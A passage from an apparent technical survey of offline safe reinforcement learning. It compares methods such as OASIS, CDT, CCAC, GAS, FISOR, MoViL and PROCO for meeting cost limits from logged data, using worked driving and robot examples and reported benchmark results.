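A simple remedy for unbalanced data is to count some trajectories more often than others. Yao and colleagues tried weights based on each trajectory's total reward and cost. This helped when the log covered the full range of behavior, but worked poorly on tempting data. (The formula they print gives high weights to costs far above the limit as well as far below it, so it may contain a slip.)

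Suppose 100 of 10,000 logged trips are safe. To make safe trips half of the training data, each must have about 50 times its original share of the weight. Any peculiarities of those 100 trips get the same extra weight, and by the standard formula for effective sample size, the reweighted log is only about as informative as 400 ordinary trips. Reweighting can't supply safe trips if the log has none.

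Reweighting therefore corrects an imbalance between behaviors that the log contains in reasonable numbers. It changes the mixture weights as if the company had recorded more trips by one driver and fewer by another, but it doesn't add the information that extra trips would have provided.

### What generated data can add

OASIS, the method that Yao and colleagues propose, creates new training data instead. It uses a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into realistic examples. The procedure has four steps:

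1. Train the diffusion model on short sequences of logged states, together with the total reward and cost of each sequence.
2. Request new sequences with a high reward and a cost within the limit.
3. Use other models trained on the log to fill in the actions between states and estimate the reward and cost of each step.
4. Train an ordinary offline method on the result.

The last step uses BCQ-Lag, which chooses among actions similar to the logged ones and adjusts a penalty on cost. Yao and colleagues also trained BCQ-Lag directly on the original data, so the comparison shows the effect of changing the data. They used six tasks in which a simulated ball, car or drone runs in a line or a circle. The datasets were tempting, with few safe examples. The cost limit was 20, which the table scales to 1:

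| Task | BCQ-Lag: reward | BCQ-Lag: cost | OASIS: reward | OASIS: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 0.51 | 1.96 | 0.28 | 0.79 |
| CarRun | 0.96 | 2.31 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| DroneRun | 0.76 | 5.19 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| BallCircle | 0.76 | 2.62 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| CarCircle | 0.79 | 3.25 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| DroneCircle | 0.88 | 3.90 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

BCQ-Lag exceeded the cost limit on all six tasks, while OASIS stayed within it on all of them. On CarCircle, OASIS reduced the cost by almost three quarters and kept nearly all of the reward, but on DroneRun it kept little of the reward. These figures are averages over three training runs. On CarCircle, the standard deviation of the cost was 0.59, so individual OASIS runs may well have exceeded the limit.

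The kind of generator mattered. When Yao and colleagues trained BCQ-Lag on data from a different generator, which produced almost the same data whatever cost they requested, it exceeded the cost limit on five of the six tasks. FISOR, another method built on a diffusion model, met the limit on five tasks. On four of those five its reward was lower than OASIS's, and on the other it was equal.

Generated data can focus training on useful behavior and join pieces of logged trajectories. On BallCircle, generated data amounting to less than 2% of the original dataset was enough to train a good policy. *Model-based Trajectory Stitching for Improved Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies a related idea to imitation learning. It uses a learned model to replace weak parts of logged trajectories with better ones, so that even plain behavior cloning can benefit from stitching.

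But a generator has no information beyond the log and whatever its design assumes. In the example with two ramps, it might produce a trip that crosses the yard safely and then merges safely from the north. The cost estimate for that merge would come from a model whose only examples of merging were safe merges from the south. If a wall hides the traffic on the north ramp, the generated data would label a dangerous action as safe.

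The safety guarantee for OASIS assumes that this case doesn't arise. It requires that, for some request, the generated states and the filled-in actions both closely match those of the best safe policy. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that violations remain difficult to eliminate entirely when the logged behavior is poor.

Generated records can also weaken pessimism if a program counts them as observations. With 100 real records of an action, the 95% Hoeffding margin for a probability is about 14 percentage points. Adding 9,900 generated records would shrink the calculated margin to 1.4 points without adding any real observations of the action.

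## Cost limits inside and outside the logged range

A company might tolerate 10 units of cost per trip on quiet rural roads but only 2 near schools. *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that decision-makers may want to compare several limits without training a new policy for each. The limits that a policy learned from a log can meet depend on how much cost the logged behavior incurred and on whether a program can combine parts of that behavior.

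### Three driving styles

Suppose the company's drivers use three styles. Every slow trip earns a reward of 2 and has no cost. Every medium trip earns 7 at a cost of 2, and every fast trip earns 10 at a cost of 10. By choosing a style at random before each trip, the company can also reach averages in between. The best average reward within each limit is then:

| Average cost limit | All three styles logged | No medium trips | No slow trips |
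|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | None |
| 1 | 4.5 | 2.8 | None |
| 2 | 7 | 3.6 | 7 |
| 6 | 8.5 | 6.8 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With all three styles in the log, a limit of 2 allows a medium trip every time, and a limit of 1 allows half slow and half medium trips. Without medium trips, the best policy for a limit of 2 drives slowly 80% of the time and fast 20% of the time, for a reward of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6. Without slow trips, no mix of the logged trips meets a limit of 1. A gap in the middle of the logged cost range therefore reduces the reward, while a gap at the bottom makes some limits impossible to meet.

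These limits apply to average cost. The policy for a limit of 1 has a cost of 2 on half of its trips, so it would fail if the limit applied to every trip. Only the slow style would meet that per-trip limit, with a reward of 2. The policy that mixes slow and fast trips exceeds its limit by even more, because one trip in five has a cost of 10, five times the limit.

The number of trips in each style also matters. If slow trips made up only 1% of the log, the table would look the same, but the program would have far less evidence about slow driving.

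### Pareto frontiers and ε-reducibility

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, summarize a log $\mathcal T$ by its best trajectories on either side of the limit $\kappa$. The *Pareto frontier* is the highest reward of any logged trajectory within the limit, and the *inverse Pareto frontier* is the highest reward of any trajectory at or above it:

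$$\text{PF}(\kappa)=\max_{\tau\in\mathcal T:\,C(\tau)\le\kappa}R(\tau),\qquad \text{IPF}(\kappa)=\max_{\tau\in\mathcal T:\,C(\tau)\ge\kappa}R(\tau)$$

A dataset is *ε-reducible* at that limit if $\text{PF}(\kappa)=\text{IPF}(\kappa)+\epsilon$, so ε is the reward of the best safe trajectory minus that of the best costly one, and it can be negative.

With all three styles and a limit of 3, the best trip within the limit earns 7 and the best trip above it earns 10, so ε is −3. A program that only maximized reward would choose fast driving and break the limit. If fast trips earned 6, ε would be +1. The same program would then choose medium driving, and the company could leave out the cost limit without changing the result. The name refers to this case, in which the safe problem reduces to an ordinary one.

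Liu and colleagues conjecture that a smaller ε makes a problem harder. Values of ε are comparable only within one task, since an ε of −3 may be large in one environment and trivial in another.

Liu and colleagues tested the conjecture on two simulated tasks, in which a four-legged robot or a drone runs between two boundaries. They made an easier version of each dataset by removing the trajectories that exceeded the cost limit and earned more reward than those at the limit. This raised ε from −0.04 to 0.19 for the four-legged robot and from −0.28 to 0.10 for the drone, as fractions of the highest logged reward. They then trained three methods that ignore cost. On the full datasets, only one of the six combinations of method and task met the limit. On the reduced datasets, four did, and the other two exceeded it by less than 20%.

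The experiment supports the conjecture, but removing high-reward, high-cost trajectories would make almost any program that imitates rewarding behavior safer. The experiment is also weak evidence that ε measures difficulty in general, because ε depends on only two trajectories. A log with one slow trip can have the same frontier as a log with five thousand slow trips.

The frontier also leaves out mixtures. In the three-style log, PF stays at 2 until the limit reaches 2, then jumps to 7. So at a limit of 1, PF is still 2, although mixing slow and medium trips earns 4.5 on average.

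### Policies that beat the frontier

Stitching can do better than the frontier even when the limit applies to every trip. Suppose each trip has two equal halves, every van passes the same depot in between, and each style earns half its reward and incurs half its cost in each half. A policy that drives the first half at medium speed and the second half slowly earns 3.5 + 1 = 4.5 at a cost of exactly 1. It matches the random mixture's average reward, and no trip exceeds a cost limit of 1.

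When costs occur within a trip can matter even more. Suppose the log contains only medium and fast trips, but medium drivers incur their whole cost before the depot and fast drivers incur theirs after it. As with the two half-safe drivers in the previous section, stitching gives a policy with no cost. This policy drives fast before the depot and at medium speed after it, for a reward of 5 + 3.5 = 8.5. PF has no value at a limit of 0, because every logged trip has a cost of at least 2.

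Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a learner with limited ability, which can hardly get more reward within the cost limit than the best safe trajectory in the log. This assumption reasonably describes imitation, but it isn't a property of the log. A higher reward than any in the log can be a warning sign. On a simulated car task, a Decision Transformer with a cost request but without their other changes got slightly more reward than the best logged trajectory, at almost 12 times the cost limit.

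### Lucky trajectories

The frontier can also be too optimistic. Suppose a fourth driver takes a blind shortcut on every trip and always earns 8. On half the trips, the road is clear and the cost is 0. On the other half, the driver meets oncoming traffic and the cost is 10. The driver does the same thing each time, so the average cost of this behavior is 5.

Adding these trips to the three-style log raises the frontier at a limit of 1 from 2 to 8, because half of the shortcut trips have no cost. It also raises ε from −8 to −2, so the problem looks easier. But a policy cloned from the zero-cost shortcut trips takes the same shortcut and costs 5 on average, since it can't control whether the road is clear. The best average reward within a limit of 1 is still 4.5, because the shortcut adds 1.2 reward per unit of cost over slow driving (6 reward for 5 units), while medium driving adds 2.5 per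 unit.

Liu and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that a policy can reliably reproduce any logged trajectory, and they warn that ε may be misleading for noisy data or very random environments. A method that estimates expected cost handles the shortcut better because it averages the zeros and tens that follow the same action, whereas selecting whole trips by their cost keeps only the zeros.

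In a separate test on the drone task, Liu and colleagues falsely labeled between 0.1% and 2% of the high-cost trajectories as low-cost, then tried two defenses. When they spread training over several trajectories near the frontier instead of relying on the single best one, the policy met the cost limit at every level of false labels. When they instead filtered out trajectories with unusual combinations of reward and cost, the policy's cost was 1.32 times the limit at the 2% level, and the filter also discarded some correctly labeled trajectories.

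Neither defense would necessarily help with the shortcut. If the fourth driver made a quarter of the trips, lucky shortcut trips would make up an eighth of the log, far too many for a filter to treat as outliers.

### Giving one policy many limits

The methods in earlier sections mostly train a policy for one fixed limit. The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) instead takes the limit at deployment. Like the Decision Transformer, it learns which actions preceded each result in the log, but the user sets a target cost as well as a target reward. After every step, the program subtracts that step's reward and cost from the targets. If the target reward is 80 and the target cost is 10, and the first step yields a reward of 3 at a cost of 1, the new targets are 77 and 9. The van therefore needs a sensor that measures cost during the trip.

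The reward and cost targets can conflict. In the three-style log, no trip earns 10 at a cost of 2, so the program must miss at least one target. Liu and colleagues train it to miss the reward target and stay within the cost limit. They take the most rewarding logged trajectory within the cost target, here a medium trip, and add a copy to the training data labeled with the impossible targets. Adding these copies lowered CDT's average cost across their five test tasks from 1.54 to 0.72 times the limit. CDT exceeded the limit on every task without the copies and met it on every task with them.

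This training also affects cost limits between the logged levels. For a target reward of 7 and a cost limit of 1, the best logged trip within the limit is a slow one, so the copies teach the program to drive slowly and earn 2. It may learn to do better from other examples, but this step doesn't teach it to combine slow and medium driving.

*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives a reason why unusual requests are unreliable. For a policy that learns from reward and cost requests in this way, the gap between the requested and actual results is at most of order

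$$\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2$$

times a factor that depends on the assumptions about the environment. Here $H$ is the number of steps, and $\alpha$ is a lower bound on the probability that the logged behavior produces the requested reward and cost together. If that probability falls from 10% to 1%, the term in brackets rises from 12 to 102. A log may contain many rewarding trips and many cheap ones but hardly any that are both.

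Even a common combination of reward and cost can be misleading if the trips that produced it were lucky. If the four drivers each made a quarter of the trips, a request for cost 0 alone would match all the slow trips and half the shortcut trips. An ideal version of the method would then take the shortcut a third of the time, at an average cost of about 1.7. If the user also asked for a reward of 8, it would take the shortcut every time, at an average cost of 5.

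The same study proposes RCDT, a method that adds an explicit cost penalty to this kind of training and adjusts the size of the penalty automatically. RCDT also gives more weight to trajectories with a good combination of reward and cost, and uses value estimates to favor high-reward actions.

### Tracking the remaining budget

Newer methods make more use of value estimates. *Constraint-Conditioned Actor-Critic for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes CCAC, which treats each logged trajectory's total cost as if it had been that driver's budget. The budget shrinks as the trip incurs cost. One neural network generates further states and actions, and a second identifies those likely to exceed a given budget. CCAC then raises their estimated cost so that the policy avoids them. Removing the two networks led to much higher costs in the paper's tests. *C2IQL*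 (Liu, Li and Zhang, 2025) also conditions a value-based method on the limit.

*GAS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates from the data the highest reward achievable within the remaining budget. It uses pieces of trajectories as well as whole ones, so it can learn from a good stretch of an otherwise poor trajectory.

GAS limits the influence of luck by replacing the maximum with an expectile, an average that gives more weight to high values. If a result is equally likely to be 0 or 10, its expectile at level $q$ is $10q$. This is 5, the ordinary average, at a level of 0.5, 8 at GAS's usual setting of 0.8, and 9.9, almost the maximum, at 0.99. Levels from 0.6 to 0.9 worked well in the experiments, but 0.99 led to violations on a drone task, which Liu, Li and colleagues attribute to lucky data.

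*Beyond Hard Constraints* separates the safety check from reward maximization. Its method, BCRL, first estimates the lowest future cost that any policy could achieve after each action. It then allows an action only if this cost is within the remaining budget, and searches for the most rewarding policy among the allowed actions.

In the example with two equal halves and a limit of 1, driving the first half at medium speed is allowed because it has a cost of 1 and the second half can be driven slowly at a cost of 0. Driving the first half fast is not allowed because it has a cost of 5. After a medium first half the remaining budget is 0, which leaves only slow driving. The policy earns 4.5 and has a cost of 1 on every trip. If the log contained no slow trips and the costs were spread evenly over the two halves, the lowest possible cost would be 2, and the program would have no allowed action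 at the start, which would show the company that it can't meet this limit with this log.

Tracking the exact remaining budget no longer works when outcomes are random. The shortcut has an expected cost of 5, so it fits an average limit of 5. But after a trip with oncoming traffic, the remaining budget is −5, and no action can satisfy it. For random environments, *Beyond Hard Constraints* therefore tracks a different quantity, chosen so that the policy still meets the limit on average.

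### Limits between logged levels

When a cost limit falls between two logged cost levels, the program must *interpolate*. The log contains behavior with costs below and above the limit, but it may contain few examples near it.

In their first test of this ability, Liu and colleagues trained CDT once per task, kept the target reward fixed and varied the target cost. Within the logged range, the actual cost rose with the target and stayed below it on average. *SaFormer* (2023) describes a similar test on three datasets for a simulated running robot, with limits at the 10th, 20th, 30th and 50th percentiles of the logged costs. The policy met 11 of the 12 limits, missing only the 10th-percentile limit on the smallest dataset, which had 202 trajectories and so only about 20 within that limit.

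Liu, Li and colleagues later compared several methods at limits from 10% to 90% of the highest logged cost. The table shows averages over eight tasks, with reward as a fraction of the highest logged reward and cost as a multiple of the limit. Tight limits are 10%, 20% and 30% of the highest logged cost, and loose limits are 70%, 80% and 90%. CAPS is the method from *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

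| Method | Tight: reward | Tight: cost | Tight: tasks within limit | Loose: reward | Loose: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 0.67 | 1.12 | 3 of 8 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| CAPS | 0.58 | 0.69 | 6 of 8 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| CCAC | 0.55 | 1.31 | 5 of 8 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| GAS | 0.66 | 0.67 | 8 of 8 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

At the loose limits, CDT used only about three quarters of the permitted cost and earned less than GAS. At the tight limits, it often exceeded the permitted cost. On four longer, more complex tasks, GAS again met the tight limits on all four, compared with two for CAPS, one for CDT and none for CCAC. Each result is an average over three limits, so a policy that passes on average may still have exceeded one of them.

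Tight limits are harder to satisfy partly because the logged data contain few trajectories near them. Across the nine datasets that Guo and colleagues used, the share of trajectories that met the chosen limit ranged from 4.9% to 28.6%, and it was below 10% in eight of them.

Averaging the actions of two logged policies can also be unsafe, even when the target cost lies between theirs. Suppose slow drivers pass a parked lorry on the left and medium drivers pass it on the right. A policy halfway between them would steer into the lorry. CDT can have this problem because it models its next action as a single bell curve, whose peak can fall between two safe actions. Choosing one driving style before the trip, or checking each action's cost as BCRL does, avoids the problem if the estimates are accurate.

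### Limits above the logged range

A limit outside the logged range requires extrapolation, and the difficulty depends on the direction. If the highest logged cost is 10, a limit of 15 is easy to meet because every logged style already meets it. The program only has to avoid behaving badly when given an unfamiliar limit.

When Liu and colleagues raised CDT's target cost above the highest cost in the log, its actual cost leveled off. A simpler policy, trained by behavior cloning with the cost limit as an extra input, did worse. Its cost rose sharply on one task, and it lost much of its reward on the others. Neither policy could use the higher limit to learn faster driving than the log contained.

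Guo and colleagues also tested CCAC by doubling the budget halfway through an episode. This never happens in the training data, where the budget can only shrink. CCAC still adapted without exceeding the new budget or losing reward, while the comparison methods either exceeded the budget or lost a notable amount of reward.

### Limits below the logged range

Going below the lowest logged cost is more dangerous, since no complete trajectory shows how to do it. Guo and colleagues tested this by removing every trajectory with a cost below 10 from six datasets, and every trajectory with a cost below 20 from three more. They retrained each method and tested it at half those costs, with limits of 5 and 10. The table compares the results with those at the same limits before the trajectories were removed. FISOR, the diffusion-based method from the previous section, aims for no violations.

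| Method | Full data: reward | Full data: cost | Full data: tasks within limit | Cheap runs removed: reward | Cheap runs removed: cost | Cheap runs removed: tasks within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 0.90 | 1.84 | 3 of 9 | 0.91 | 2.41 | 0 of 9 |
| FISOR | 0.51 | 0.27 | 8 of 9 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 9 of 9 |
| CCAC | 0.91 | 0.39 | 9 of 9 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 9 of 9 |

CDT already exceeded the limit on six tasks with the full data, so the missing trajectories explain only part of its failure. CCAC stayed within the limit on every task and kept most of its reward. Guo and colleagues also tried other limits below the cut-off, from 3 to 9 on six tasks and from 3 to 18 on the other three. They report that CCAC adapted to them. These results are averages, and on one car task CCAC's average cost was 0.45 times the limit with a standard deviation of 1.39, so some episodes must have gone well over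 the limit.

Guo and colleagues point to the safe stretches inside unsafe trajectories. In that car task, an episode has 300 steps and each step outside the permitted zone costs 1, so a trajectory with a cost of 10 still contains 290 cost-free steps. Removing the low-cost trajectories eliminated the complete examples of safe driving but left many safe steps. The medium and fast trips were similar, with costs that fell on opposite sides of the depot.

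The lowest limit that a method that can stitch can meet is therefore the lowest cost of any policy whose steps the log covers, which can be below the cost of every logged trajectory. In the depot example, this limit is 0 when the costs fall in different halves and 2 when every medium and fast trip incurs its cost evenly.

Methods differ in how close they can get to this boundary. Liu, Li and colleagues write that GAS mainly selects better pieces from safe data and doesn't build new safe trajectories by combining safe and unsafe ones. CCAC's success is less certain than it appears in the table. In the GAS comparison, CCAC's cost was 3.65 times the tight limits on a task with a rolling ball, while Guo and colleagues measured 0.27 times their limit on the same task. The two teams used different limits, and CCAC may also be sensitive to how it is trained.

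Going below the covered range requires an assumption about behavior that nobody recorded, like the straight line in the earlier example of following gaps. One such assumption is that driving more slowly always lowers the cost. It suits three of the benchmark tasks, where a robot incurs cost only when it exceeds a speed limit. On a motorway, however, a van that drives much more slowly than the traffic may cause more near misses as other drivers brake and overtake. Nobody can tell from a log of medium and fast trips at what speed that begins.

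## Logs with few or no violations

A policy trained only on safe trips can still be unsafe. If none of n logged trips caused harm, we can be 95% confident that the logged drivers cause harm on at most about 3/n of trips. But the learned policy will sometimes act differently from those drivers, and the log has no examples of the harm that can follow. Whether the policy stays safe depends on whether the log shows a safe way to continue from each state, and on how the recordings end.

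### The argument for safe-only logs

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that pessimism can be enough to learn safe behavior from such logs. A pessimistic policy avoids unlogged actions and the logged actions that lead to them. If every logged state is safe, a policy that stays in those states is safe too.

They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic method approximately solves a constrained problem even if nobody has specified a constraint. The cost in this implicit problem is

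$$c(s,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } d_0(s,a)=0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $d_0$ is the distribution of steps in the log, and the cost limit is zero. It follows that the learned policy visits only safe states, with high probability, under two conditions. The log must cover only safe states, and at least one safe policy must stay within the log. The logged drivers don't have to be safe themselves. A careless driver's trips qualify if each recording stops before any harm occurs.

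Li and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated one-legged robot, the hopper, whose episodes end when it falls or after 1,000 steps. They replaced the true rewards with zeros or with their negatives, so the rewards did not encourage the robot to stay upright. In one dataset, the logged policy fell after 457 steps on average. When trained on this dataset with ATAC, a pessimistic method, the robot stayed up for more than 995 steps with either false reward. It stayed up for 541 steps with behavior cloning, and for 539 with IQL, a popular method without explicit pessimism, when the rewards were zero.

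Cloning lacks this protection because it doesn't account for later outcomes. In a small grid world, Li and colleagues cut short every trajectory that touched lava. A pessimistic method trained on false rewards still reached the goal, while the cloned policy failed.

If the argument holds, nobody has to record patients coming to harm in order to train a safe treatment policy.

### A robot stopped before each collision

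*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* describes a log that looks safe but from which a policy can learn dangerous behavior. An operator stops a robot whenever it is about to hit something, so the log contains fast approaches and no crashes. The last recorded state violates no constraint, but without the operator the robot's momentum would carry it into the obstacle.

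Suppose a robot drives along a corridor towards a wall at a speed of 0, 1, 2 or 3 squares per step. At each step it keeps its speed or changes it by one, and then moves. It crashes if there are fewer free squares ahead than it has to move. Only the operator can use the emergency stop.

A typical run starts six squares from the wall at speed 3. The robot keeps its speed for two steps and has no squares left, and the operator stops it. Without the operator, the robot could only have slowed to speed 2, so it would have crashed.

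### Feasible states and the backward recursion

A state is feasible if some policy can avoid violations forever from there. The final state of the run, at speed 3 with no squares left, is not yet a violation but is infeasible.

A standard way to find the feasible states is to start with all the states that break no rule, $K_0$, and repeatedly remove those from which every action risks leaving the set:

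$$K_{k+1}=\{s\in K_k:\ \text{some action leads from } s \text{ into } K_k \text{ with probability } 1\}$$

The set $K_k$ contains the states from which the robot can stay safe for at least $k$ more steps.

In the corridor, braking is always the safest choice. The first round removes the states from which the robot crashes at the next step even if it brakes. At speed 2 it has to move at least one square, so it crashes if no squares are free. At speed 3 it has to move at least two, so it crashes if fewer than two are free.

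The second round removes one more state, speed 3 with two free squares. From there, the robot can brake to speed 2 and move two squares without crashing, but this leaves it at speed 2 with no free squares, a state the first round removed. A third round removes nothing, so the calculation ends.

| Free squares ahead | Speed 0 or 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Feasible | Removed in round 1 | Removed in round 1 |
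| 1 | Feasible | Feasible | Removed in round 1 |
| 2 | Feasible | Feasible | Removed in round 2 |
| 3 or more | Feasible | Feasible | Feasible |

With three free squares ahead at speed 3, the robot is safe only if it brakes immediately. The logged robot kept its speed there.

With continuous positions and speeds, the recursion may never finish. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* proves that, under some technical conditions, the sets still shrink to exactly the feasible states. The main condition is that small changes in a state or action cause only small changes in the distribution of next states.

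### How a learner treats the interrupted runs

Making the table requires knowing how the robot moves, but an offline learner has only the log. If the robot keeps its speed with three squares left in every logged run, every logged path leads to the infeasible state, where the log contains no further action. No policy limited to the logged actions is safe, so Li and colleagues' result doesn't apply.

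Suppose the log also contains careful runs, in which the robot brakes with three squares left and comes to a standstill at the wall. The log then contains a safe policy, but the fast run covers the last three squares in one step and the careful run takes two, so the fast run earns more under a reward for speed. With a pessimistic method, the robot will still brake if the method treats the operator's stop as missing data, because it then gives the infeasible state the worst plausible value. If the data instead mark the stop as a normal end of the episode, the method counts no harm after it, and the robot may keep its speed.

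When Li and colleagues used false rewards, they removed the final step of each fall from their data, because otherwise falling would have counted as a way to stay within the log. They also tested the effect of this removal with the true rewards. On hopper data from a random policy, the policy ATAC learned stayed up for 79 steps with the falls in the data and 567 without them. On the other four hopper datasets, removing the falls made little difference to ATAC.

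*Survival Instinct in Offline RL*, the web page for a paper by Li, Misra and colleagues, describes safety interventions as beneficial because they keep unsafe states out of the data. In the corridor, interventions help only if the log also includes examples of the robot braking in time and the learner doesn't treat the operator's stop as a harmless ending.

Li and colleagues also tested their argument on DSRL datasets. They removed every step that had a cost and trained two pessimistic methods on the rest. On the eight tasks with the simplest robot, ATAC met the cost limit on five. The best specialized method for each task, trained on the full data, met it on four. But the limit was about 34 units of cost per episode, and ATAC's average cost was above 17 on all eight tasks, so its policies still committed violations even though their training data contained none.

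### How FISOR learns feasibility

Other methods try to learn which states are feasible. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, introduced FISOR, the diffusion-based method from the earlier comparisons. It estimates the worst future violation instead of the sum of future costs. Let $h(s)$ be positive if a state breaks a rule and negative if it doesn't. The feasibility value of a state is

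$$V_h^\star(s)=\min_{\pi}\,\max_{t\ge 0}\,h(s_t)$$

and the state is feasible if this value is at most zero. This suits neural networks better than a sum of costs, which has to be exactly zero for a safe state. A network's estimate rarely is, but it can easily be well below zero.

In feasible states, FISOR looks for the most rewarding action that keeps the robot feasible. In infeasible states, it ignores reward and tries to make the violation as small as possible. It learns the feasibility values from logged steps by repeating the update

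$$Q_h(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\max\{h(s),\,V_h(s')\}$$

where $V_h(s')$ is close to the lowest value among the actions logged in the next state.

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, which builds on FISOR, sets $h$ to −1 for safe states and 25 for unsafe ones. A state $k$ steps before an unavoidable crash then has a value of $26\gamma^k-1$. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.95$, this is positive only for $k$ up to 63, so the method would miss crashes further away.

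If the log contains no violations, $h$ is −1 in every recorded state, and a value of −1 everywhere satisfies the update. The method then treats every state as feasible, even one just before a crash, and concentrates on reward. FISOR and its 2026 successor both assume that the log contains safe and unsafe trajectories.

### What the logged drivers must have done

Monotone Viability Learning (MoViL) avoids discounting by running the backward recursion on the log itself. In each round, it counts a logged step as a success if it causes no violation and ends in a state that survived the previous round. A neural network estimates the share of successes in each state, and the method removes states whose share is below a threshold $p_{\min}$, usually 0.1. In round $k$, however, it keeps any recorded state that was followed in the log by at least $k$ steps without a violation, even if the state's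 estimated share is below the threshold.

Its recovery theorem states what the logged drivers must have done for this to work. Take any set $C$ of states that break no rule. In every state of $C$, the logged policy must have a probability of at least $\alpha$ of taking a step that causes no violation and stays in $C$. Suppose also that the network's estimates are at most $\varepsilon_-$ too low or $\varepsilon_+$ too high, and that each action has only one possible outcome. If

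$$\varepsilon_+ < p_{\min}\le \alpha-\varepsilon_-$$

then the method keeps every state in $C$, and in the limit it keeps no infeasible state. If $C$ contains all the feasible states, the method recovers them exactly.

With three free squares at speed 3, braking is the only action that keeps the robot feasible. Suppose 20% of the logged visits to this state come from careful drivers, who always brake, and the other drivers never brake. Then $\alpha$ is at most 0.2. If $\alpha$ is exactly 0.2 and the estimates are off by at most 0.05, a threshold of 0.1 satisfies the condition.

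If careful drivers make only 8% of the visits to the few states where only one action is safe, no threshold works, because it would have to be both above 0.05 and at most 0.03. The method may then remove a feasible state, and in later rounds it may also remove earlier states from which most logged runs lead to it. It can't restore removed states. The careful drivers' share of these visits matters more than their share of the whole log.

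The theorem requires predictable outcomes because the network estimates only the overall share of successes. If each action has a single outcome, any positive share means that at least one action reliably works. On a dry floor, for example, a 90% share could mean that nine in ten drivers braked in time, so the state would be feasible. On a slippery floor, every action in some state might carry a 10% risk of a crash. The share of successes would still be 90%, so the method would keep the state, but a robot that faced this risk 20 times would have only about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of avoiding a crash.

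The theorem also requires accurate estimates in states where the log may contain no action, such as the one where the operator steps in. If the log has no violations, every step counts as a success in every round, and the log gives no basis for removing anything. The company could avoid this by labeling each emergency stop as a violation. Keeping speed with three squares left would then count as a failure, and braking would still count as a success.

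MoViL works well when the log does contain violations. In a test with a simulated car and a round obstacle, it wrongly accepted 0.4% of infeasible states and wrongly rejected 0.6% of feasible ones. FISOR accepted no infeasible states but rejected 5.5% of feasible ones. MoViL also stayed within a cost limit of 10 on all 17 robot and driving tasks, with an average cost below 0.5 per episode.

### PROCO on 17 tasks without unsafe data

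*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* tests learning from logs without violations. The researchers removed all unsafe data from 17 Safety-Gymnasium datasets and trained existing methods on the rest. They then combined three of these methods with PROCO, which generates simulated violations. The table gives average results, with costs divided by 10. A task counts as safe if its scaled cost is at most 1, so a safe policy may still have up to 10 units of cost per episode.

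| Method | Reward | Cost | Safe tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 0.36 | 4.44 | 0 of 17 |
| FISOR | 0.50 | 10.70 | 0 of 17 |
| FISOR with PROCO | 0.14 | 0.60 | 15 of 17 |
| LSPC | 0.38 | 6.99 | 2 of 17 |
| LSPC with PROCO | 0.19 | 1.44 | 8 of 17 |
| CAPS | 0.38 | 4.96 | 1 of 17 |
| CAPS with PROCO | 0.11 | 0.69 | 12 of 17 |

FISOR is designed to avoid all violations, but it averaged 107 units of cost per episode and did worse than plain behavior cloning. In a separate test with a four-legged robot, its feasibility values could not separate feasible states from infeasible ones, and the policy departed from the logged behavior to get more reward. The result resembles that of training on tempting data, although the researchers had removed every recorded violation.

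PROCO reduced FISOR's cost by 94%, but the average reward fell from 0.50 to 0.14, on a scale from 0 for the worst logged return to 1 for the best. On several tasks, the safe policy earned very little reward, including 0.00 on one where a simulated car presses buttons. The policies for two running robots with a speed limit did better, keeping about half of FISOR's reward with no cost.

These results show that training on safe data doesn't always produce a safe policy. They don't contradict Li and colleagues' theorem, because the comparison leaves out ATAC and the other methods the theorem covers. The filtered datasets may also not meet the theorem's second condition, that a safe policy exists within the log.

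### What PROCO adds to the log

PROCO uses a written safety rule and up to 100 examples of unsafe steps. It works as follows:

1. A language model turns the rule into a program that labels states as safe or unsafe. Its instructions are to make the program stricter than the rule.
2. The researchers' software checks the program. It must label every unsafe example correctly, and the share of safe logged states that it labels unsafe must fall within a chosen range. If the program fails, the language model tries again with feedback.
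3. Several neural networks learn from the log to predict the next state after each action.
4. Starting from logged states, these networks simulate short continuations with some random variation in the actions. PROCO keeps only the continuations that contain a violation.
5. The underlying method, such as FISOR, learns feasibility from the logged and simulated steps together. For the simulated steps, it uses the worst of the networks' predictions.

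In the corridor, the networks can learn from earlier steps that a robot at speed 3 moves at least two squares. From the state with no squares left, they would predict a position beyond the wall, which the program would label a crash. The learner can then work backwards to find that the robot should have braked with three squares left.

The written rule and the unsafe examples add new information, but the simulated crashes are extrapolated from the log. Errors build up with each simulated step, so PROCO works best when a violation is only a few steps away. The stricter program helps by labeling states near a violation as unsafe too. In the tests, longer simulations made policies less safe on navigation tasks, where the robot's movement is harder to predict, but had no clear effect on tasks with a speed limit.

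Leaving out the simulations, the stricter labels or the checks on the program also reduced safety. Programs written by the language model DeepSeek R1 led to less safe policies than those written by o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the written rule leaves out a hazard, the simulations are unlikely to reveal it, because the program has no instruction to label it.

### Adding unsafe data back

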